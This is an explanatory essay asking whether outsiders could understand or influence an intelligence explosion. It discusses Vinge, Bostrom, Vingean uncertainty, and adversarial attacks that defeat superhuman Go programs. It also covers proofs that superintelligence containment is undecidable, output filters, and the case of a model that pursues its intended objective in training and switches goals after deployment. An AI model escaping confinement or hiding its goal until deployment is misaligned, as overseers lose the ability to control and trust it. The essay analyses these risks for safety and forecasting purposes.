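# Would an intelligence explosion be incomprehensible to outsiders, and could they still influence it?

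## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it would mean not to understand one

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI systems themselves, that carries them far beyond human ability. In a process called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. The expected result is superintelligence, a system that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later added the claim that existing models of the future would fail once smarter-than-human minds drove events, and he called that point the "Singularity".

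Many people have since concluded that outsiders could neither foresee nor understand such an event, and some also conclude that outsiders could not steer it. These are three separate conclusions, and Good's original argument contains none of them.

### Good's argument and its modern form

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human. It could produce even better machines, which would in turn be better designers. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

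A machine that beats every human at everything intellectual is, by definition, also a better designer of machines than any human. It should then be able to improve on itself. People, by assumption, built the first such machine, so a better designer should be able to build a better one, as long as better machines are possible and skill is what it takes to find them. For this to be an "explosion", the improvements must also not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, a condition that growth models are used to study.

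According to the best-known sentence in Good's paper, people will have nothing left to invent after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in full in Vinge 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*). Good was therefore picturing people whom the machine has far surpassed but who can still take useful instruction from it. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought, wrongly, that one would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

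Researchers now tend to define an intelligence explosion by its pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" in which years of advances happen in months or less. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They describe a growing workforce rather than Good's single brilliant designer: as AI systems do more of the work of AI research, they add to the effective number of researchers, and this larger workforce produces better systems, which enlarge it further. The paper focuses on software because an improved system can start doing research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

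They consider an intelligence explosion possible but write that "much uncertainty" remains. They think the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably bringing those gains close to it.

Neither definition involves comprehension. A year's worth of progress compressed into one month is still an amount that people have followed many times before. Chan and colleagues do worry that humans who drop out of the research will lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems, but they present this as a possible consequence of automation, not as part of what they mean by an intelligence explosion.

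### A story nobody could write

The claim that an intelligence explosion would be incomprehensible began as a difficulty in writing fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that in 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. Scientists in the story would try the device on chimpanzees first. His younger sister found the outline fairly dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote that part. John W. Campbell, editor of *Analog*, bought the story, and it came out in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!" Its hero, a chimpanzee named Norman, has a computer-boosted mind that is accidentally connected to the United States government's files, and he spends much of his escape trying to shut off the flood of irrelevant facts. Vinge put off the story with a human hero, which he considered the important one.

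Vinge did propose it as a sequel. According to Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), which takes the anecdote from the writer Ted Chiang, Campbell rejected it because no one can write a story about a character with superhuman intelligence. The site's author thinks this is silly, since Campbell's magazine had described space travel decades before NASA existed and atomic bombs before 1945. The comparison isn't quite fair to Campbell, because a writer can understand a rocket without having seen one, but has to think a superhuman character's thoughts before putting them on the page. Vinge didn't face this problem with the chimpanzee, since he was writing about a mind less intelligent than his own. Still, the objection has some force against a broad reading of Campbell's rule, because a story can show what a superhuman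 character does, and what happens to everyone else, without describing the character's thoughts.

Vinge turned this private difficulty into a general thesis. His *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* traces his public statements of it to a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* and to the 1993 essay, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. By 1993 he was describing the difficulty as one his whole profession faced. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead. Now, he wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future", and their most diligent extrapolations soon reached the unknowable. He called the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

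Part of Vinge's reasoning concerned speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can simulate outcomes in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. But speed alone gives only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. He thought "strong superhumanity" would be much stranger, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight.

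Towards the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge tried to describe strongly superhuman minds. They would exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. He thought this new era was too different to fit the usual frame of good and evil, which assumes isolated minds with narrow channels between them.

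The wall that careful novelists hit is weak evidence that an intelligence explosion would be incomprehensible. A novelist needs scenes, motives and characters who can talk, while a forecaster or a regulator may need much less. Vinge did not claim to have much more evidence. He wrote that he had only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the event.

Vinge's pessimism about control rests largely on grounds other than incomprehensibility. He thought nobody could prevent the Singularity because every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one merely lets someone else get it first. He also thought confinement would fail because a captive that thinks a million times faster than its keepers has a year to plan its escape for every half-minute that passes outside. Both arguments would hold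 even if people understood the machine rather well. Still, he left some room for influence. He wrote, "We are the initiators", and thought people were free to set the initial conditions, much as a small disturbance can start a large avalanche. But he added that the right nudge might not be clear, so ignorance could still limit people's ability to steer the outcome.

### "Unknowable" and "less understandable"

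In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, commenting on Vinge's essay, pointed out that "the singularity" could refer to at least three claims: that technological change becomes extremely fast (Verticality), that superintelligence comes into existence (Superintelligence), and that people cannot know beforehand what comes after (Unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom doubted that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did, and he thought it unfortunate that some people had made it part of the definition.

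He was right to separate unpredictability from speed and intelligence. Speed and intelligence are properties of the process, while unpredictability also depends on who is forecasting and what they are trying to forecast. A demolition charge goes off too fast for anyone to follow, but the engineer can say beforehand where the chimney will fall. A tax lawyer finds deductions her client has never heard of, but the client can be fairly sure that his bill will go down. To get from a fast process and a very clever agent to an unforeseeable future, one needs a further premise that must itself be argued for, such as that no mind can foresee what a much smarter mind will bring about.

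Bostrom also suggested that people may be able to influence the values of the first superintelligence, since they will build it or become it. A superintelligence with very advanced technology would have great power to make the world fit those values. Someone who knew the values could therefore predict something about the outcome, even without knowing how it would come about. This forecast depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. Bostrom granted that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody meant to give it, though he thought this would result from a serious mistake. If that mistake is easy to make, the forecast is less reliable.

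He also noticed that Unpredictability is the strong claim that people cannot know what the world will be like after the singularity, not just that they know little about it. Anyone who fully believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because no one could anticipate the consequences of anything done now.

Vinge defended a weaker position when critics pressed him in an email discussion that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) held on the Extropians list, a forum for people interested in radical technology. On 16 September he reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of further technical progress, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

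This claim is much weaker than "unknowable". It only compares new progress with past progress, so it leaves room for some understanding, perhaps a lot. It is also about forms of progress, not the whole future. The word "qualitatively" retains part of the stronger claim, because it implies that the new advances would be harder to understand, and in a different way, so more study of the familiar sort might not be enough. But Vinge added that his view did not specify or restrict the shape of the post-human world, and that he liked to speculate about it, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

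The economist Robin Hanson had organised the exchange around Vinge's ideas in the hope of testing something definite, and at this point he gave up. He complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. The complaint was fair about timing and speed, since Vinge had strong opinions on both and would not argue for them. On understanding, though, the modest version is more useful, because if comprehension comes in degrees, we can ask how much of it people would lose, about which things, and whether some people would lose more than others.

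In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge used the softer wording, describing what lies beyond a singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He noted that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity fails, and that nothing necessarily becomes infinite there. He thought a "hard takeoff", a transition of perhaps less than 100 hours with no obvious warning signs, was quite possibly beyond rational planning, but he saw many reasons to be hopeful if the change took years. The resulting minds might be equally superhuman in both cases.

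### Outsiders and insiders

How understandable progress is depends on who is trying to understand it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguishes between outsiders, who are unaccelerated humans watching an intelligence explosion, and insiders, who are minds taking part in it.

Vinge had drawn much the same contrast on the mailing list. Suppose people copy human minds onto computers (uploading) and then run the copies faster and faster. As Finney and colleagues record, he held that the participants "would not become much greater within themselves", since each would be the original person at a higher speed. To the outside world, though, a form of superhumanity would still exist. The insiders might find their lives quite ordinary, but an outsider who went away for a weekend would come back to find that they had lived through centuries.

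In a newspaper, an "insider" at an AI company is someone who works there. In Hutter's sense, that employee is an outsider, like a regulator or a member of the public, as long as she thinks at human speed with a human brain. Her far better access matters, but it doesn't make her one of the accelerated minds. Vinge had high hopes for what he called intelligence amplification, in which computers extend human thought without replacing the human. In the 2005 talk, he suggested that it might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway, and so preserve some thoughtful control. A person with enough such help would be somewhere between an insider and an outsider.

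### Five ways of not understanding

How much an outsider fails to understand depends on what they need to know. Hal Finney illustrated this with insects, in response to the common claim that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects, so we will understand nothing. Insects don't understand anything in our sense, but their model of their surroundings works tolerably well around humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, which is often a sound policy. Lice and cockroaches have flourished around people without any notion of what people are doing. The example is a little generous to insects, since nothing in a cockroach's model prepares it for insecticide, but a creature can still be right about what concerns it while ignorant of the rest.

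For human outsiders, "incomprehensible" may mean any of five things.

Outsiders may be unable to predict what a system will do next, or what outcome its actions will lead to. A taxi passenger in a strange city cannot tell which street the driver will turn into, but she knows where she will end up because she gave the address. A guest in the kitchen can watch every ingredient go into the pot and still have no idea what dinner will be.

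Outsiders may also fail to keep up in time. They could understand each step, but the steps come too fast, or there are too many of them, for anyone to take them in before they matter. A traveller with school French can read a printed notice about a platform change but miss the same words over a loudspeaker. A different failure is not following the reasons, which means not seeing why a step is right, or why a method works, even with time to spare and a willing teacher. A patient may take a heart drug for twenty years, feel better for it, and never manage to follow her doctor's account of the chemistry. Slowing things down would help the traveller but not the patient, which is how to tell the two failures apart.

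Last, outsiders may not know what it is like to be one of the minds involved. A man born without a sense of smell can learn which perfumes sell and why without knowing what jasmine smells like. Classics of Science Fiction borrows the word *umwelt* from the science writer Ed Yong to describe the world as a given creature's senses present it, and concedes that people may be unable to imagine being a dog. Being a machine may not be like anything at all, but Vinge's insiders include altered and uploaded humans, and the question of what it is like to be one of them plainly arises.

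The older texts don't consistently separate these meanings. Campbell's objection to the sequel was mostly about what it is like to be the hero, and perhaps about following his reasons, since the author would have to supply both. The image of the opaque wall was about outcomes. Vinge's remark that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye" was about keeping up. His 1998 wording, about progress that is less understandable, comes closest to the question of following the reasons.

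One of Bostrom's examples shows that we could understand an outcome in one sense but not in others. Suppose we learned for certain that the future universe will contain as much pleasure as physics permits. We would know its purpose, but human scientists might be unable to work out what arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, so much of the outcome would remain unknown. Even a complete physical description would not tell us what those pleasures felt like.

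## Predicting what a smarter system does and what it brings about

An observer can be unable to guess a smarter system's next action and still be nearly certain of the outcome. The usual example is Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that beat the human world champion in a 1997 match. If a spectator could predict every move Deep Blue would make, she could play at least as well as it did by working out what it would do in her position and making that move. Since she can't play that well, there must be moves she can't predict.

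Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The last condition is necessary because anyone can learn to play a simple game like tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a smarter machine then has no better move that could surprise them.

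The spectator must also work without a machine. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict every move by working through all of Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. In principle she could predict the moves correctly, but she would finish long after the game had ended. If a computer examines a hundred million positions a second and she examines one a second without sleeping, she will need more than three years to reproduce one second of its work.

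Vinge's principle is also about predicting every move. A decent club player can predict many of Deep Blue's moves, because some are forced and others are obvious. For example, if an opponent takes its queen, Deep Blue will usually recapture. The club player is still not nearly as good as Deep Blue, since a player who goes wrong on one move in ten will lose to almost any strong opponent.

### The same guesses, opposite forecasts

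Not knowing what Deep Blue will do is different from thinking that it moves at random. Suppose that before each of its turns, the spectator writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will play, she can give each 5 per cent. Her numbers will be accurate in a modest sense, because Deep Blue will play one in twenty of the moves she lists.

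A hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities she assigns to Deep Blue's moves. On any single turn, she has the same expectations for both players' moves, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose badly.

In a simplified case, the spectator faces a position with four plausible moves. She knows that one keeps a winning position and the other three lose, but she can't calculate far enough to tell which, so she gives each a 25 per cent chance of being the good move. She believes that Deep Blue can calculate that far, so she will conclude that whichever move it plays is the good one. The probability she gives to Deep Blue playing the good move is therefore 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1. She learns nothing about a move's quality from seeing RandomBlue play it, so for RandomBlue the probability is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. After ten such positions,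 she still expects Deep Blue to be winning, while RandomBlue's chance of having played the good move every time is 0.25 to the tenth power, or slightly less than one in a million.

Her probabilities leave out the connection between which move a player makes and how good that move is. When Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she suspects that it has found a strong move she missed, but when RandomBlue does so, she thinks it has blundered by chance. The comparison works only because she can't work out every line to the end. If she could, she would know the winning move in advance and would no longer give the four moves equal chances.

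This state of mind is Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer is less sure of a smarter agent's next action while being surer of the result it will reach. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on the second half of it. If one player's rating is higher than another's by some gap, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

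where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With no gap the formula gives 0.5. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76, a gap of 400 gives 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99. Someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can make this forecast from two ratings, and the forecast gets sharper as the stronger player gets harder to follow.

This forecast takes little effort, but it relies on a lot of existing information. The ratings come from many earlier games, the rules don't change, and everyone knows what each player is trying to do.

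### When the stronger player loses

Elo forecasts also assume that a player who beats most opponents will probably beat the next one. In the board game Go, this assumption has failed for programs far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. These adversaries won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by luring it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. In the best-known attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around some of the attacker's stones and doesn't protect the ring before the attacker captures all of it. Human experts can learn to beat superhuman programs this way without help from a computer.

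Unlike an ordinary opponent, the adversaries trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run it on any position to see how it would reply. Predicting moves with a machine's help in this way is consistent with Vinge's principle. A human expert who uses the attack has no such help during the game, but she can still foresee the blunder that will decide it, even though she couldn't predict the rest of KataGo's moves.

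In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching a superhuman Go program to avoid a trap that a beginner can avoid, and all three failed against newly trained adversaries. The first was a method KataGo's developer had already adopted, which was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program around a different type of neural network. The win rates depend partly on how much KataGo searches before each move, measured in "visits". KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 visits.

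| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against a fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences and more search both made KataGo harder to beat, but the new adversary in the fourth row still used less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train its victim. Another adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, using a new kind of attack in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so a later defence might work better.

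Outsiders can take some hope from this, because a much weaker player beat a much stronger one by studying it. But the stronger player did not change while its adversaries practised, and a system that changed every week would not give outsiders that chance. The results also suggest that a superhuman system is less likely to succeed at its job than its record implies if someone else has a reason to make it fail.

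### Strategies that nobody thought of

A Go player can list the legal moves even if she can't tell which is best, but outside games an observer may not know what the options are. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable if an observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in her own mind. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she knows that it won't physically interfere with the board.

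Her confidence depends on the program being able to act only by choosing chess moves. Yudkowsky gave the deliberately silly example of a perfect tic-tac-toe player, which can only draw against a person who knows the game unless it can turn some of its circuits into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch the person in the face. The world allows many more actions than the rules of any game do, so a forecast based on the rules is reliable only for a system that cannot act outside them.

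A system doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them in this way. It may search among possibilities that people find hard to handle and find something unexpected, even if it is worse than they are at the task overall. So a surprising action is only weak evidence of superior intelligence.

In a stronger form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't have. Yudkowsky imagined people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might well understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, with no explanation or demonstration, they would have no reason to think it would work. They would neither predict the solution nor recognise it when they saw it.

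Someone who cannot judge a plan can often judge its result, provided that the result comes soon and she can live with a failure. If she can't tell from a sketch whether an air conditioner will work, she can run one for an afternoon and notice whether the room gets cooler. She can't test a plan this way when its effects take decades or cannot be undone, so her inability to judge it beforehand matters a great deal.

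It is hard to say how often humans would be in this position. One reason to expect it often is that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated the twentieth, although they were just as human as the people who lived in it. It would be odd if ours were the first generation with no important facts left to learn. But some domains seem well understood. Chemists have good reason to think that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions, because they know why such reactions don't change the atomic nucleus. Human psychology is much less settled, and people have often been surprised by what influences them, so an outsider should probably worry more about unexpected forms of persuasion than about surprises in chemistry.

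### A proof of unpredictability

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turns the chess argument into a short proof about superintelligence. He defines unpredictability as "our inability to precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can make such predictions.

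The argument works only if it supposes that a person can predict all of the superintelligence's decisions. Someone can predict that it will answer "56" when a user asks for seven times eight without being a superintelligence herself. Refuting the supposition shows only that there is at least one decision she can't predict. The proof doesn't show how many she would miss, or which ones, so she might still predict nearly all of them, including the ones she cares about.

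She might also learn about a decision without having to be clever. A train passenger who has never seen a timetable knows the next stop if someone announces it. If a superintelligence reliably announced its actions before taking them, people could predict those actions without being able to think of them. They would need grounds for trusting the announcements, and the proof doesn't cover whether they could have any.

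The proof also doesn't apply to recognising a good decision once someone has shown it. Most people would struggle to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anybody can check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. A chess player who would never have found a sacrifice can often see the point of it when the machine plays out the next few moves. The air conditioner example shows that this isn't always possible, but we have to work out whether it is case by case, because the proof is only about prediction.

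Yampolskiy concedes much of this. He accepts that people may do better than random guessing, and he treats unpredictability as a matter of degree, measurable by how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that an observer's surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence between her and the system. That seems reasonable for actions, but not for results in chess, where a wider Elo gap makes the winner less surprising.

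He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility", though safer AI is still worth pursuing. This does not follow from the proof. A chess program's opponent cannot predict its moves, but a simple filter between the program and the board can guarantee that it never plays an illegal one. The conclusion would also require showing that nobody can separate dangerous actions from harmless ones as reliably as a filter separates illegal moves from legal ones.

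### What no program can check about every program

Several researchers have tried to show this with computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute given unlimited time and memory. Its most famous result is Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever.

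The underlying argument uses a supposed checker to construct a case that the checker gets wrong. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. Suppose a verifier can read the code of any AI model and always report correctly whether the model's outputs are acceptable. An adversary can then build a model that runs a copy of the verifier on the model's own code and does the opposite of the verdict, producing an unacceptable output if the verdict is "aligned" and only acceptable ones if it is "misaligned". The verifier is wrong about this model either way, so no verifier can be right about every model.

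The best-known application to superintelligence reaches a similar result with a different argument. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a preprint of an article published in 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues ask whether a program could decide if running another program will harm humans. They assume that such a decider exists, then construct a program that runs an arbitrary program T on some input and, if T stops, runs a routine that harms humans. This program does harm exactly when T stops, so the decider could be used to determine whether any given T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the decider cannot exist.

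To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any other program and that its input may be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that containment is "incomputable". They also use Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from halting to almost any question about behaviour, to suggest that people might not be able to tell when superintelligence has arrived. By this theorem, no program can decide for every program whether it has a given property, as long as the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. One such property is whether a program will ever print the letter X.

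These results show that no single method can decide the question for every program. The physicist Matthew Fox stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that Rice's theorem leaves open whether one can decide it for a particular program. People settle individual cases all the time. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops plainly never prints X.

The containment theorem also depends on a demanding definition. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to stop any program that would harm humans and to let every other program run. A more cautious strategy, which the proof does not rule out, could refuse to run any program that it cannot prove harmless. It would fail their test because it would block many harmless programs, but it would not let a harmful one through. Its drawback is practical, since people would soon stop using a strategy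 that blocked every useful program.

Fox also objects that Rice's theorem applies only to properties shared by every program that computes the same function, not to how each program computes it. Suppose a program writes a dangerous secret into its memory, erases it, and then produces an innocent answer. Its output is the same as that of a program that never touched the secret, but anyone watching its memory could have read the secret. If containment includes not leaking secrets along the way, it depends partly on how a program works, and Rice's theorem no longer shows that it is undecidable. Fox grants that containment would be undecidable on the definition that Alfonseca and colleagues use, and he suspects that it may turn out to be undecidable anyway. His objection removes one proof but does not provide a way to check whether a program is contained.

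The possibility of writing programs so that someone can check them is more useful to an outsider. Melo and colleagues point out that one can start with a finite set of components proven to have a property, combine them only in ways that preserve it, and obtain infinitely many systems that all have it. Nobody then needs to examine an arbitrary program. Ordinary feed-forward neural networks, in which data pass through a fixed number of layers, are easier to check in one respect because they always finish. Given a test for acceptable outputs, a checker could in principle try every possible input, but an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10^301 possible values, far too many to try in practice.

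They also propose a less demanding approach, which applies the test to each output before it reaches the world and returns a harmless default if the output fails. This is the same method as the illegal-move filter, and it provides a guarantee for any system that always finishes. But somebody has to write the test. That is easy for legal chess moves, but a test for plans like the air conditioner sketch would have to recognise consequences that its writers cannot foresee, so the guarantee would cover only the consequences they can.

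Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated and rejected the appeal to checkable programs. Engineers can formally verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need general programming languages, powerful sensors and the whole world as input, so they think it could not be verified this way. This is a serious practical objection, but it is an engineering judgement that their theorem does not establish. The objection also applies less to a system in which a small, verified component controls what a large, unverified one is allowed to do.

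Researchers have drawn very different recommendations from the same mathematics. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) infer from undecidability and irreducibility that perfect alignment is unattainable in sufficiently general systems. They propose accepting some misalignment and letting a variety of AI agents keep one another in check. Melo and colleagues, starting from Turing's and Rice's theorems, recommend building alignment into a system's architecture from the beginning. The two groups disagree largely about whether anyone can make a system general enough to be useful and restricted enough to check, a question neither theorem settles.

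### Forecasts at a coarser scale

Even where a method of prediction exists, it may be too slow to help. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find out what they will do is to compute every step. Predicting the state of such a process after a million steps requires computing all million of them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether this still holds for someone who doesn't need every detail. They studied cellular automata made of a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule sets the new value for each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible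 rules. Some produce patterns that look random.

The researchers grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that predicts how the blocks change. The simpler rule counted only if running the original automaton and then converting the result into blocks gave the same answer as converting the starting row into blocks and then running the simpler rule. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

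Rule 146 is one of the successes. Its small-scale behaviour looks random, but if you divide the row into blocks of three and mark only the blocks whose cells are all 1, the pattern of marks follows rule 128. Under rule 128 a cell stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, so every unbroken run of 1s shrinks from both ends until it vanishes. An observer can therefore predict when the large structures will be gone without being able to predict any particular cell.

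This does not quite show that irreducible processes have interesting large-scale forecasts, because nobody has proved rule 146 irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of such a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. They found a predictable coarse description of rule 110, but it is trivial. It tracks only blocks with the sequence 01010, which may occur in the starting row but which the rule never produces, so every later row is blank. They also showed that running rule 110 and rule 128 side by side in the same cells gives an irreducible automaton with a less trivial coarse forecast.

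The trivial result may be more encouraging than it looks. It guarantees that a certain thing will never happen again, even though nobody can forecast the details of the process by a shortcut. Outsiders would often be content with such a guarantee. But they can't assume that the events they most want to rule out will have a description this simple, and for an AI system acting in the world, there is no short list of 256 rules they could check to find out.

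### Predicting the destination

Forecasts about a superintelligence need not start from its program. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world that AI dominates. Nielsen uses "predict" to mean regarding some futures as more likely than others, and people can begin by excluding futures that the laws of physics forbid. If special relativity is right, faster-than-light signals would allow messages into the past, so physicists have good reason to think that nobody will ever send such a signal. In 1982 researchers used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without being able to design it. These limits are reliable but loose, because they leave many futures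 possible, both good and terrible.

Economics may also help predict what a smarter system does. Bostrom thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, parts of their behaviour would be predictable from economic rationality. For example, an agent that uses ten units of energy to get something it could make with five will tend to lose ground to one that doesn't. But he suspected there might be only one superintelligence, and a lone superintelligence would be under much less pressure to use resources efficiently.

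Another kind of forecast relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means, such as energy, materials and continued existence, because these are useful for almost any large project. Yampolskiy cites an example in which people find a huge alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but they infer from its superconducting cables that something in it needs electricity delivered efficiently. Bostrom similarly expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, which makes sense if nearly any goal benefits from more matter.

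Forecasters can use instrumental convergence without knowing a system's goal, but the goal must be open-ended. A system that only wants to finish a crossword has little use for vast resources. The forecast offers outsiders little comfort, because the system could use the materials they are made of and the energy they consume. It also gives almost no detail, just as someone can know that a rival company will want money and office space without knowing what it will sell.

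Bostrom's track hypothesis would allow much more detailed predictions. He argued that a superintelligence could make the world fit its values. If so, each value it might hold corresponds to a final state of the world, the one that maximizes that value. Bostrom compared the possible courses toward these states to tracks, because once events were on one, they would approach its end state and stay there. He thought there might be fairly few plausible tracks, since the likely values are those that influential people will hold when they build the first superintelligence.

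This is Vingean uncertainty on the largest possible scale, because the goal fixes the outcome without revealing the steps that lead to it. The hypothesis assumes that one set of values wins out and doesn't change afterwards. Bostrom argued for the second assumption on the grounds that greater intelligence gives a mind no reason to abandon its most basic aims. Even so, the hypothesis works only if the forecaster knows the goal, which is a bigger weakness here than it was in the forecast about Deep Blue.

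A chess match that may be fixed shows how much a forecast depends on knowing what the player wants. Suppose the stronger player is rated 800 points higher, but a spectator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has bribed him to lose. A player that good can surely lose if he wants to, so she forecasts his score as 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. If the gap were 400 points, her forecast would be 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.82. As the gap grows, her forecast rises towards 0.9 but never passes it, because his greater skill makes her surer that he will get the result he wants, but no surer which result that is.

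Deep Blue's programmers built it to win at chess, and the rules of chess define winning. Developers of modern AI systems train them on examples and rewards, and the resulting system may pursue a different goal from the one they intended. Melo and colleagues describe the possibility that a large model pursues the intended objective during training and switches to another after deployment. Its record before deployment would look the same whether or not it was going to switch. An employer has a similar problem with a recruit who arrives early every day of his trial period, since he may be punctual or may just want the job.

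Knowing the goal would not be enough either, if the goal leaves out things that people care about. Yampolskiy observes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Deep Blue could sacrifice a knight to win without harming anybody, because nothing in chess matters except the result. A correct forecast that a superintelligence will cure a disease may still omit what the system does to the hospital's budget, the water supply or the patients in the trial.

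## Forecasting the pace of self-improvement

Forecasting the pace of an intelligence explosion requires less knowledge than forecasting actions or outcomes. A saver can work out when her money will double without knowing what the bank does with it, and outsiders might likewise be able to predict how fast the explosion would go without following any of the research. In the debate about Vinge's ideas, Robin Hanson treated pace and comprehensibility separately. In *Singularity* (1998), he accepted the phrase "qualitatively less understandable" without much argument but questioned Vinge's claims about timing.

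To predict a balance, though, the saver has to know the interest rate, and the rate has to stay constant. The nearest equivalent for an intelligence explosion is a number called the returns to research.

### A model with one unknown

Let R stand for all the AI research done so far and S for the level of AI software. The simplest model supposes that

S = R^r.

The exponent r measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as capable if r = 2, but 41 per cent more capable if r = 0.5.

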